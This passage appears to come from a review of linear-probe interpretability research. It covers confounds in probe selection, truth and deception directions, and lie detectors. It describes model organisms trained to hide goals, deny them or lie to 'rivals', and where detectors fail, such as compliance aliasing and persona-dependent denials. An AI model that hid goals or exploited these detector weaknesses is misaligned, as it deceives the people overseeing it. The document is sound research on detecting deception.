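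AUROC did not reliably indicate which probes were selective. Its rank correlation with sensitivity to the nuisance ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across the settings and models. Checking that a probe responds to its target didn't identify the selective probes either. On the restaurant reviews, every probe with near-best accuracy responded strongly to edits that reversed the opinion of the service, with shifts of 0.84 to 1.19, but their shifts in response to the same kind of edit for food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

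The two Amazon settings show that a probe for one concept can respond to another even when the two have no natural link. Negative reviews contain negation about twice as often as positive ones, while first-person wording is about equally common in both. Klein selected training reviews so that each nuisance had the same 90% correlation with sentiment. The probes learned this correlation from the selected reviews, and the typical shift was larger for first-person wording (0.12 to 0.17) than for negation (0.05 to 0.06).

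Naowarat and colleagues offer weaker evidence on occupation and gender, using the same collection of biographies but with 28 professions and the older model BERT. A classifier could partly predict gender from the profession subspace, whether they found that subspace with logistic regression or with LEACE. However, this test does not hold profession fixed. Most nurses in the collection are women, so even a subspace that encoded only profession would help predict gender. Klein's edits avoid this problem because they do not change the surgeon's profession.

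Their results also show that a test of overlap can depend on which concept it starts from. The gender subspace appeared to contain no information about profession, but it has only one dimension, which could hardly distinguish 28 professions. Starting from profession, erasing the LEACE subspace made gender harder to predict from what remained, while erasing the subspace found by logistic regression did not.

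### What remains with balanced texts

When the nuisance was equally common in both classes, most of the systematic effect disappeared. Among probes with near-best accuracy, the average shifts were within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and both Amazon settings, but ranged from 0.02 to 0.28 for the restaurant reviews in Qwen. The best AUROC for the service probes in Qwen also fell from 0.966 to 0.924, which suggests that part of the earlier accuracy came from information about food.

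Overlap between the directions explains some of the remaining sensitivity. With balanced texts, the difference of means for A is a. If a and b both have length 1, B therefore shifts the score by the cosine between them, as in the earlier score x + 0.6y. In the restaurant reviews, the service and food directions had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83. Predictions of the difference of means' sensitivity to food, based on the geometry of the directions, had an average error of 0.11.

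The two causes can act together. If the cosine between a and b is 0.6 and the training texts have the 90% correlation, the direction a + 0.8b gives the score 1.48x + 1.4y, so B moves the score about 95% as far as A does.

Klein tested both causes, correlated data and overlapping directions, on artificial activations with 256 dimensions. When the directions were perpendicular, the shift rose from about zero with balanced data to about 0.75 at the 90% correlation, close to the derived value of 0.8. When the data was balanced and the overlap increased, the shift rose by 0.83 to 0.87 for the standard probes, while their AUROC changed by at most 0.03.

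On real reviews, trained probes avoided much of this effect because their directions tilted away from the nuisance concept's direction. The logistic probe with the best development accuracy on balanced restaurant reviews had a shift of 0.13 in Qwen and about zero in Gemma.

Individual reviews can change a lot even when the average shift is near zero, because the edits raise some service scores and lower others. For the restaurant reviews in Qwen, the typical average shift was 0.07, but the typical size of a change, ignoring its sign, was 0.25. The placebo edits gave 0.06, but they changed far less of the text than the crowd workers' rewrites, so some of the difference may reflect the amount of rewriting.

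### Choosing among equally accurate probes

Researchers who can't balance their training texts can still choose a better probe if they have nuisance labels for the texts they use to select it. Klein's most reliable rule was to calculate the AUROC only on texts where the target and the nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and complain about the food. On these texts, the score T + αN separates the classes by 1 − α instead of 1, so noise causes more errors when α is large. A high AUROC on these texts doesn't prove that a probe is selective, since a score of −N would also rank them perfectly.

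Some probes did badly on this test. The Qwen service probes with near-best overall accuracy had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.69 on these reviews. In a supplementary test on online comments, the most accurate toxicity probes had AUROCs below 0.5, meaning that they usually ranked harmless comments about Muslims or LGBTQ people above toxic comments that mentioned neither group.

Choosing probes by this rule instead of by ordinary accuracy reduced the average shift in Qwen from 0.69 to 0.54 for food, from 0.22 to 0.13 for gender and from 0.17 to 0.11 for the first person. The shift for negation was already small and stayed at 0.04. The average loss in AUROC was at most 0.012. When the candidates also included probes fitted after erasing the nuisance's own direction, the shifts fell to 0.34 for food, 0.03 for gender and 0.07 for the first person, with a loss of at most 0.007. Even with the best available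 choice, the service score was still fairly sensitive to the food.

The edits are the weakest part of the study. No new human annotators checked them, and the two judges often disagreed. Two other language models flagged 12 to 22% of the accepted negation edits as having changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or as having broken the text. The restaurant results depend on only 86 accepted edits. Including rejected edits raises the range for near-best probes in Qwen from 0.46–0.89 to 0.61–1.15, so the exact sizes are uncertain. With or without the rejected edits, though, equally accurate probes can differ widely.

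The 90% correlation is realistic for the biographies, where 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women. For first-person wording, the correlation is artificial and serves as a stress test. Klein tested only linear probes on two fairly small models, and measured which features of a text affect the probes' scores, but not how the models use that information.

### Nuisances that nobody has labelled

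These checks work only for nuisances that someone has thought of. Format, for example, is easy to overlook in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers often train probes for this ability on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which also differ in format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe this way on Llama-3.1-8B, then had another model rewrite chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

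The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as evaluations. It classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions as evaluations, but none of the conversational test items. Rewriting chat messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style.

Devbunova then trained a second probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. It misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and recognized all the conversational test items. This is good evidence that balanced training removed the dependence on format, but weaker evidence that the probe had found evaluation awareness. The conversational "tests" were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, and the held-out examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the probe could have learned to recognize the datasets. Noël (2026) likewise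 found in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* that a direction with no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial part of published probe scores.

The obvious confound for a truth probe is how probable the sentence is, and for a grammar probe it is the identity of the word. Many words almost always belong to the same part of speech, so a probe could identify nouns and verbs by recognizing individual words. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, control for several such features at once by predicting the activation from the features instead of the features from the activation. They use word vectors, grammatical labels and other known properties of the text, then leave out one set of features and measure how much worse the prediction gets.

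In BERT and two speech models, leaving out the grammatical features made predictions of the activations worse even when the word vectors were included, though leaving out the word vectors made them worse by more. The activations therefore contain some grammatical information that those word vectors don't explain. But an ordinary part-of-speech probe trained on the same activations could still get much of its accuracy from recognizing words, so it is not necessarily selective.

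## What do truth and deception directions respond to besides truth?

A statement's score along a truth direction can depend on grammar, the model's instructions and the role the model is playing, as well as on whether the statement is true. Researchers have tested truth directions against more confounding factors than directions for any other concept, partly because a reliable truth score could help catch a model lying. In this research, a lie usually means a statement that contradicts the answer the model gives when it has no reason to mislead anyone.

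### Truth and negation

Early truth probes learned from affirmative statements, such as "Galileo Galilei lived in Italy", and failed when researchers inserted the word "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They approximate the activation at the end of a statement as

h = m + τ·t_G + τp·t_P.

Here m is the average activation for statements with the same topic and form, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, also points towards the true statements when they are affirmative, but it points towards the false ones when they are negated.

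The difference of means between true and false statements is therefore 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the mixture t_G + t_P. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) separates t_G from t_P by adding the affirmative and negated directions to get the first and subtracting them to get the second.

The product τp is 1 exactly when the sentence would be true without any "not", so it is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". The direction t_P could therefore reflect something as simple as an association between Paris and France, whatever the sentence claims about them.

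The equation also predicts how badly the affirmative direction fails. If we project negated statements onto t_G + t_P, the gap between the average true and false scores is

2(t_G − t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

When the two vectors are equally long, the gap is zero. When t_P is longer, false negated statements score higher than true ones.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found both cases in different layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on similar statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, t_G became dominant and the affirmative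 probes began to work on negated statements too. Truth and polarity are therefore mixed mainly in the earlier layers.

Training on both forms largely solves the problem. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on the two directions that distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted t_G once, on the model Qwen3-32B, and used it unchanged in 15 fine-tuned models. The AUROC on new statements was between 0.94 and 1.00, which is good evidence that the direction is stable. However, when the threshold allowed 1% false positives, the typical detection rate was only 50%.

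Besides negation, the wording of the prompt and the difficulty of the statements can also change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the new truth directions for simple facts were almost perpendicular to the old ones. A low cosine alone would be weak evidence of a change, but the old probes also became much less accurate in some layers. In a test of difficulty, a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of 0.57 when the list grew to five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists had an AUROC of 0.82, so the longer statements did contain linearly readable information about truth that the first probe missed.

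### General and specific truth directions

In their study of the truthfulness spectrum, Ying and colleagues tested whether one direction covers different kinds of truth. They collected true and false statements of five types:

- definitional, such as the number of sides of a triangle
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as whether a conclusion follows from its premises
- fictional, such as who carried the Ring in Tolkien's story
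- ethical, where the "true" examples describe acceptable behaviour

In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four, but the same probes failed on two new sets of lies. For the sycophantic set, Ying and colleagues recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked again with an invented biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer, and paired it with a case in which the model had kept its original answer.

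For the expectation-inverted set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user therefore expected false statements, so a true statement violated that expectation and counted as a lie. A probe that measured only literal truth would have an AUROC of 0 on this set, and one that measured only agreement with the user's expectation would have an AUROC of 1.

The probes trained on the five truth types had AUROCs of about 0.55 on both sets, so on the expectation-inverted set they did not reliably measure either literal truth or the user's expectation. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five truth types, which means it tended to rank false statements above true ones.

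A direction that works for all the sets does exist, even though training on a single type doesn't find it. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets together, it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. This can't be a direction for literal truth, because the labels reverse on the expectation-inverted set. The joint probe was also trained on labelled examples of every kind of lie, so its success doesn't show that it would detect a new kind.

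The Mahalanobis cosine between two probes, which is the correlation between their scores, explained 98% of the variance in AUROC when one probe was tested on the other's data, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The close fit is not very surprising, because if a probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect, any score that correlates strongly with it will also rank the test examples well. Computing the measure requires a probe for the new domain, so we can't use it to predict whether a truth probe will catch a kind of lie for which nobody has labels.

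Chat training appears to separate sycophantic lying from other falsehoods. Before chat training, probes trained on the other truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller one. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison shows that the two changes occur together, but it doesn't establish that one causes the other.

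Ying and colleagues looked for directions of different generality by training a probe on all the domains, erasing its direction and repeating the process. This gave several perpendicular directions that each worked across domains. The first one's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test about insider trading. After erasing these general directions, they still found others that separated true from false in one domain but were close to chance elsewhere. General and specific directions therefore coexist in the same activations, and an ordinary probe may combine them.

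The domain-specific directions were better for steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, Ying and colleagues measured the ratio between the probability of the correct answer to a factual question and that of a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. Steering along the domain-specific directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small, and the test favours directions learned from facts. The general direction also reflects sycophancy, and steering along the sycophancy-specific direction lowered the ratio even more. Still, the direction that detects the most kinds of lie does not necessarily control them.

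### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

A truth probe can fail in a new context because its training examples never distinguished truth from something else. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrated this with a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit and a user asks for it. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival.

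| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose we train a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is supposed to be honest. The secret bit and the prescribed answer are equal in every example, so a second probe trained to predict the prescribed answer would have the same activations and labels, and would be the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. We can't determine which of the two the probe measures by testing it further on allies.

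In conversations with rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. When the probe ranks a pair of examples correctly by truth, it therefore ranks them wrongly by prescribed answer, and vice versa. Its AUROCs for the two add up to 1, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for truth has an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game. The trained model answered falsely in every test conversation with a rival. Each prompt assigned random letters to the two possible answers, so a probe couldn't succeed just by predicting which letter came next. In the last layer, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on conversations with rivals over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations.

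The secret bit was still linearly readable with the second probe. Without that probe, one might have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth. The second probe had to rank both ally and rival conversations correctly, so it was not simply the first one with its sign reversed. In four models trained by reinforcement learning, the cosine between the two probes in the last layer was between 0.53 and 0.59.

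Jayabahu notes a parallel with negation, in which the user's role corresponds to polarity and the prescribed answer to t_P. Training only on allies is like training only on affirmative statements, because in both cases the probe can mix two directions and the labels don't determine which will dominate. In a Llama and a Mistral model that had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the probes trained on allies still had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for truth.

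Even the choice of prompt can affect which of the two a probe measures. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on that prompt's ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.080 on its rival conversations. A probe trained on a different prompt had an AUROC of 0.986 on the same rival conversations. Both probes had classified the ally conversations perfectly. Across 14 prompts, retraining the probe for each prompt gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while one fixed probe gave AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000, so most of the apparent variation in the model's representation of truth came from retraining the probe.

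The experiment has two important weaknesses. The probe trained on both roles had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. More seriously, the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. In a version where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, probes trained on both roles stayed at chance until layer 16 and later reached 1.000, while the probe trained on allies fell to 0.374 on rivals. But this model lied to rivals only about half the time, so the test doesn't reproduce the main result.

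The direction used to read the bit also had little effect on the answers. Adding it to the fully deceptive Gemma model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. The experiment therefore shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it in this form to answer.

Correctness and commitment to an answer can coincide in ordinary conversation too. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a truth probe on a model's first answers, then applied it unchanged as the conversation continued. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score moved with the answer the model kept after the user replied.

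### Role-play and following instructions

Role-play separates truth from what the model is supposed to say. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models factual questions. Each model answered once as the usual helpful assistant and once as a character who would get the answer wrong, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly and the character answered incorrectly. They then tested eight existing probes for truth, lies or deception.

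Most of the probes seemed to work in Llama-3.3-70B, but the system prompt alone was enough to identify the false answers. In a harder version, von Klinski and colleagues placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt. They also built three tests in which the true answer had a feature that usually goes with falsehood:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds the false answer more probable.
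- Character's belief: the character privately believes something false, but the prompt doesn't require the model to say it.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, and only the wrong answer has them.

The table gives the AUROC for truth in Llama-3.3-70B for a new probe and five of the existing ones, which are described by their training data.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
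|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Stories with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
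| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The compliance test was the hardest. Seven of the eight existing probes had AUROCs below 0.5, and the eighth did well only because its score was reversed, as its AUROC of 0.196 with separate prompts shows. Since truth and compliance are exact opposites in this test, an AUROC of 0.105 for truth is an AUROC of 0.895 for compliance. Aliasing is a likely cause, because when a user asks the model to state a fact, a true statement also follows the instruction and a false one breaks it. A probe trained on such conversations could learn to detect either truth or compliance.

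The new probe was trained on true and false facts, their negations, and questions that the system prompt told the model to answer wrongly. These last examples serve the same purpose as the rivals in Jayabahu's game. The probe's perfect results on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising because its training data separated truth from both. Its AUROC of 0.976 with the same character prompt is better evidence because it was not trained on the characters. Other nuisances probably remain. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but had an AUROC of 0.171 with the same character prompt.

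All these scores treat the default assistant's answer as the truth. A probe that followed the flat-earther's beliefs would fail the test but might still measure something real about the character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied this with historical figures such as Darwin. They calibrated truth scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B to speak as a historical figure raised scores by only 0.05 for falsehoods the figure would have believed.

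Some other kinds of training had larger effects. A more intensive form of character training raised the scores by 0.12. The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. This training raised the scores of false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28. The truth direction also rotated (the cosine between the probes before and after training was about 0.58), so Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model.

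Role-play therefore changes what a model says much more than it changes this kind of truth score. This fits with the result for the probe trained on facts in chat format, which scored 0.885 with the same character prompt. The character still had some effect, because for all 15 historical personas, scores for falsehoods the persona would have believed rose relative to scores for falsehoods on the same topics that it would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues supplied the statements, so their results may not apply to falsehoods the model would produce on its own.

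### Fiction and loyalty

Some detectors are trained to detect the intention to deceive rather than false statements. One common design presents the same true statements after an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and trains a probe to tell the two cases apart. Since the statements are the same in both cases, the probe doesn't have to learn whether a statement is true. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard probe of this kind often flagged harmless fiction in Gemma-2-9B.

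The same probe also responded to disloyalty, even when the model was honest. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson who was supposed to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes. The probe flagged the truthful reply as deceptive, but a probe trained with instructions about outright lying classified it correctly.

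The standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374 across the dataset that includes the Boeing case, where prompts put the model under pressure to lie. This means it tended to score truthful replies as more deceptive than lies. A probe that detected only the pressure would have an AUROC near 0.5 if true and false replies came from similar prompts. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may score telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

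Across 2,000 trained probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. Picking the best set of instructions for each of ten datasets raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. This gain is somewhat optimistic because the probes were picked using the test data. When each dataset was split in two, the probe that was best on one half was also best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

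Probes trained directly on each dataset had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies, although these probes may also use features specific to a dataset. As with sycophantic lies, the failure of a general-purpose probe doesn't show that the information is missing.

### Where lie detectors work, and where they don't

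Other evaluations have been more encouraging, at least for models that lie because a prompt tells or tempts them to. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four detectors on 31 models. Two were activation probes, one used the probabilities of the model's replies to unrelated questions, and one was another language model that read the model's reasoning. All four generally did better on more capable models.

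The results were much worse for "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 of them to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, while still mentioning it in their written reasoning. For the three detectors that didn't read the reasoning, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where guessing would score 0.50.

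Part of the drop came from the threshold. One probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.52 but an AUROC of 0.75, so its scores still partly separated lies from honest responses. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in how an earlier study had set its threshold. With the error corrected, the share of lies the detector caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%. A high AUROC is therefore not enough for practical use, because the threshold also has to work on new conversations.

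Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on most of the same kinds of model organism. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations in which the context showed whether the model's last statement was false. In many of them, the model first answers a question honestly or dishonestly, and the user then asks whether the answer was accurate. The model's "Yes" or "No" can be true or false in either case. If all four combinations are equally common, neither the word "Yes" nor the honesty of the first answer predicts whether the final reply is a lie, so neither can stand in for truth in these conversations.

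In the most convincing test, two model organisms each denied having a particular hidden goal, and only one was lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the written reasoning so that the conversations had the same structure, and a probe distinguished the two models with an AUROC of 0.995. The visible reply could not explain this result because both models made the same denial.

The probes also classified the answers that models developed in China gave to politically sensitive questions well. All four types of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. The truthful and false answers were worded differently in this test, which could account for some of that accuracy.

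These results show what a detector can extract from the activations, but they are weaker evidence for a single truth direction. The probe in the denial test was a small transformer that took input from several layers and many tokens, and even the simpler linear probes combined scores from several layers. Across the eight organisms, the models' own probabilities for admitting or denying a lie were about as informative as the transformer probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908. Much of what the probe detected was therefore also available from the models' replies to a follow-up question.

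The scores also depended on the model's context. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model organism to promote a fictional company to enterprise customers and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. With enterprise customers, the probe detected 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. With free users, it detected only 2% of the denials of the same goal. They suggest that the "free-tier" persona may in some sense believe it has no such goal. If so, the probe could be right about the current persona but miss a goal the model pursues with other users.

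## Do personality, moral and emotion directions share a common component?

Directions for related concepts can overlap because each contains some of the same vector. If that vector represents something general, such as moral relevance or pleasantness, a score for loyalty will also rise for texts about fairness, and steering towards one personality trait may also strengthen others. Researchers have looked for such shared components among moral values, personality traits and emotions.

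### Six moral foundations

Moral Foundations Theory, from social psychology, divides moral concerns into six foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson trained a separate linear probe for each foundation at every layer of three OLMo models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of sentences generated by a language model. Each pair contained a sentence involving the foundation and a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic.

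At layer 7 of the smallest model, the directions for the six moral foundations had a mean cosine of 0.26. Two random directions in its 2,048 dimensions would typically have a cosine within 0.02 of zero. Every pair of foundations had a positive cosine at every layer, between 0.14 and 0.35.

The fair comparison for this figure is the matched non-moral set, whose mean cosine was only 0.013, because the moral probes each had their own neutral twins. The figure is lower than the 0.53 of the six non-moral probes that shared one pool of neutral sentences, but sharing a pool creates overlap by itself.

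The matched comparison shows that the method did not create the 0.26 overlap, but it is weaker evidence that the overlap is specific to morality. The six foundations are all kinds of moral concern, whereas the non-moral concepts (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) have little to do with one another. Six related non-moral concepts, such as six sports or six kinds of weather, might overlap just as much.

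The common component could also be general emotional charge, since sentences about cruelty or betrayal are usually more emotional than the neutral sentences they are paired with. Sentiment was the only emotional concept among the non-moral ones, and a single concept can't show what emotional concepts share. Reblitz-Richardson describes the missing control, a set of emotional but non-moral concepts with matched neutral sentences, but did not run it.

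### Why six overlapping directions can span five dimensions

The study also counted how many principal components (perpendicular directions of greatest variation) were needed to cover 90% of the variance among the six probe directions. The answer was five at every layer, which seems to conflict with a common component. A simple model shows that it doesn't. Suppose that each direction is

dᵢ = √c · m + √(1 − c) · uᵢ,

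where m is the common vector, uᵢ is specific to one foundation, and all these vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The cosine between any two of the directions is then c. With c = 0.26, each direction is 0.51m + 0.86uᵢ, so the common part accounts for about a quarter of its squared length.

Before finding the components, the analysis subtracts the average of the six directions, which removes m. The remainders add up to zero, so they span at most five dimensions, and in this model they vary equally along all five. The analysis would therefore count five components whether c was 0 or 0.9. It also counted five before the language model was trained. A count of five shows that the directions have not merged into one, but only their cosines can show whether they have something in common.

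In the smallest model, the mean cosine was 0.06 at the start of training, rose to 0.34 after 5,000 steps and fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. The rise is hard to interpret because the first probes performed at chance and their directions were mostly noise. The fall is easier to interpret because probe accuracy stayed between 96 and 98%. The moral directions seem to have moved slightly apart while remaining just as easy to read.

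A test with different texts raises doubts about how general the directions are. Reblitz-Richardson computed difference-of-means directions in the 7-billion-parameter model from 30 short scenarios that psychologists had written and validated. The directions for different foundations had a mean cosine of at least 0.42 at every layer. But the scenario direction for each foundation had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the direction for the same foundation from the original sentences, so these two were less alike than the scenario directions for different foundations.

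Part of this gap comes from the method. Each foundation had only five scenarios, so noise lowers the cosine between the two sets. All the directions within a set shared a neutral baseline, which raises the cosines within that set. Even so, much of the common component may come from a particular set of texts rather than from morality.

The overlaps also did not follow Moral Foundations Theory, which supplied the categories. The theory puts care, fairness and liberty in one set, as protections for individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another, as values that bind groups. But the most consistent pair in the smallest model was care and sanctity, one from each set. The statistical test for the predicted grouping could not have been conclusive, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two sets of three, so the p-value could never be lower than 0.10.

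### How much does steering one trait change another?

Personality research offers better evidence about causal entanglement, because many of its experiments steer the model and score several traits. Most use the Big Five traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-of-means direction for each end of these five scales in Qwen2.5-7B, by comparing activations from answers where the model was prompted to show a trait with those where it was prompted to suppress it.

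Several of the directions overlapped strongly, with cosines of 0.60 between "nervous" and "careless", 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless", and 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable". Feng and colleagues attribute these overlaps to associations and stereotypes in the training text, such as the idea that calm people are dependable.

The model's default manner could also create a common component. Without steering, Qwen scored 96.1 out of 100 for calmness and 93.5 for dependability, so a prompt that suppresses nervousness and one that suppresses carelessness may both produce answers close to its ordinary ones. Subtracting these similar answers when computing the "nervous" and "careless" directions would give both directions a common part, just as subtracting a shared neutral pool does.

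In the steering test, Feng and colleagues added only the "nervous" vector. At the highest strength, nervousness rose from 13.0 to 96.8 and carelessness from 2.8 to 18.2. The 15.4-point side effect was 18% of the 83.8-point intended effect. They conclude that steering remains on target even though the vectors are not perpendicular.

The side effect is also much smaller than expected from the cosine. If the vectors are about equally long, steering with "nervous" at the highest strength, 2, had a component of 2 × 0.60 = 1.2 along "careless". Steering with "careless" itself at a strength of 1 raised carelessness to 83.8. Either the part that the two vectors share does not make the model careless, or the rest of the "nervous" vector counteracts it.

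The two vectors may have opposite effects on a third behaviour. Qwen gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of a set of harmful prompts without steering, 29.1% with the "careless" vector and 21.1% with the "nervous" one. These differences are only about four points, so noise could explain some of them.

In a second test, Feng and colleagues fixed the strength of the "outgoing" vector and varied that of the "compassionate" one. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. This is good evidence that these two traits can be changed almost independently, but the test covers only one pair, and both scores were already high.

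### Forcing the traits to be perpendicular

A broader test gave very different results. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered two models towards and away from each of the Big Five traits, and had another language model rate the answers on all five from 1 to 5. They then repeated the experiment after making the directions exactly perpendicular to one another. The table shows the difference in ratings between positive and negative steering in Llama-3-8B.

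| Steered trait | Its own change | Largest change in another trait | Own change, perpendicular | Largest other change, perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
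| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

The largest side effect averaged 3.1 points with the original directions, the same as the intended effect, and still averaged 2.9 with perpendicular directions. In the second model, from Mistral, using perpendicular directions reduced it from 2.6 to 2.2. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim conclude that the traits depend on one another, and that steering moves the model along a broad social axis instead of changing one trait alone.

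Geometry helps explain why the perpendicular directions made so little difference. The method, Löwdin orthonormalization, turns all the directions away from each other at once and moves them as little as possible. Two directions with a cosine of 0.60 are 53 degrees apart, so each turns only 18 degrees and keeps a cosine of 0.95 with its original direction. A vector that has moved so little is likely to have much the same effects, including side effects.

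To steer openness without changing agreeableness, the openness vector has to be perpendicular to whatever later layers use to read agreeableness, as in the example with the concepts A and B. Making it perpendicular to the vector that steers agreeableness is therefore also the wrong goal.

In an earlier study from the same group, removing the overlap did much more harm. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, report cosines from 0.04 between extraversion and conscientiousness to 0.68 between extraversion and openness. Making all five directions perpendicular led to a "substantial drop in steering efficacy", though they give no figure for it. They therefore removed the overlap only between pairs with a cosine above 0.5. They think some of the shared part is necessary for coherent text, and that removing it pushes the activations outside their normal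 range.

The two results are hard to reconcile, since steering strength hardly changed in the later study. They may differ because the studies removed the overlap in different ways. Given the published cosines, Löwdin's method would leave an average cosine of about 0.92 between each of the five new directions and its original. Subtracting from openness its component along extraversion would leave a cosine of only 0.73 with the original openness direction, and subtracting the other three traits as well could lower it further.

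Fluency ratings were lower in the later study, which used perpendicular directions, than in the earlier one. For positive steering towards openness, the rating was about 4.4 out of 5, compared with 5.0. For negative steering, it was 2.8, compared with 3.8. Other differences between the experiments may have contributed to the drop.

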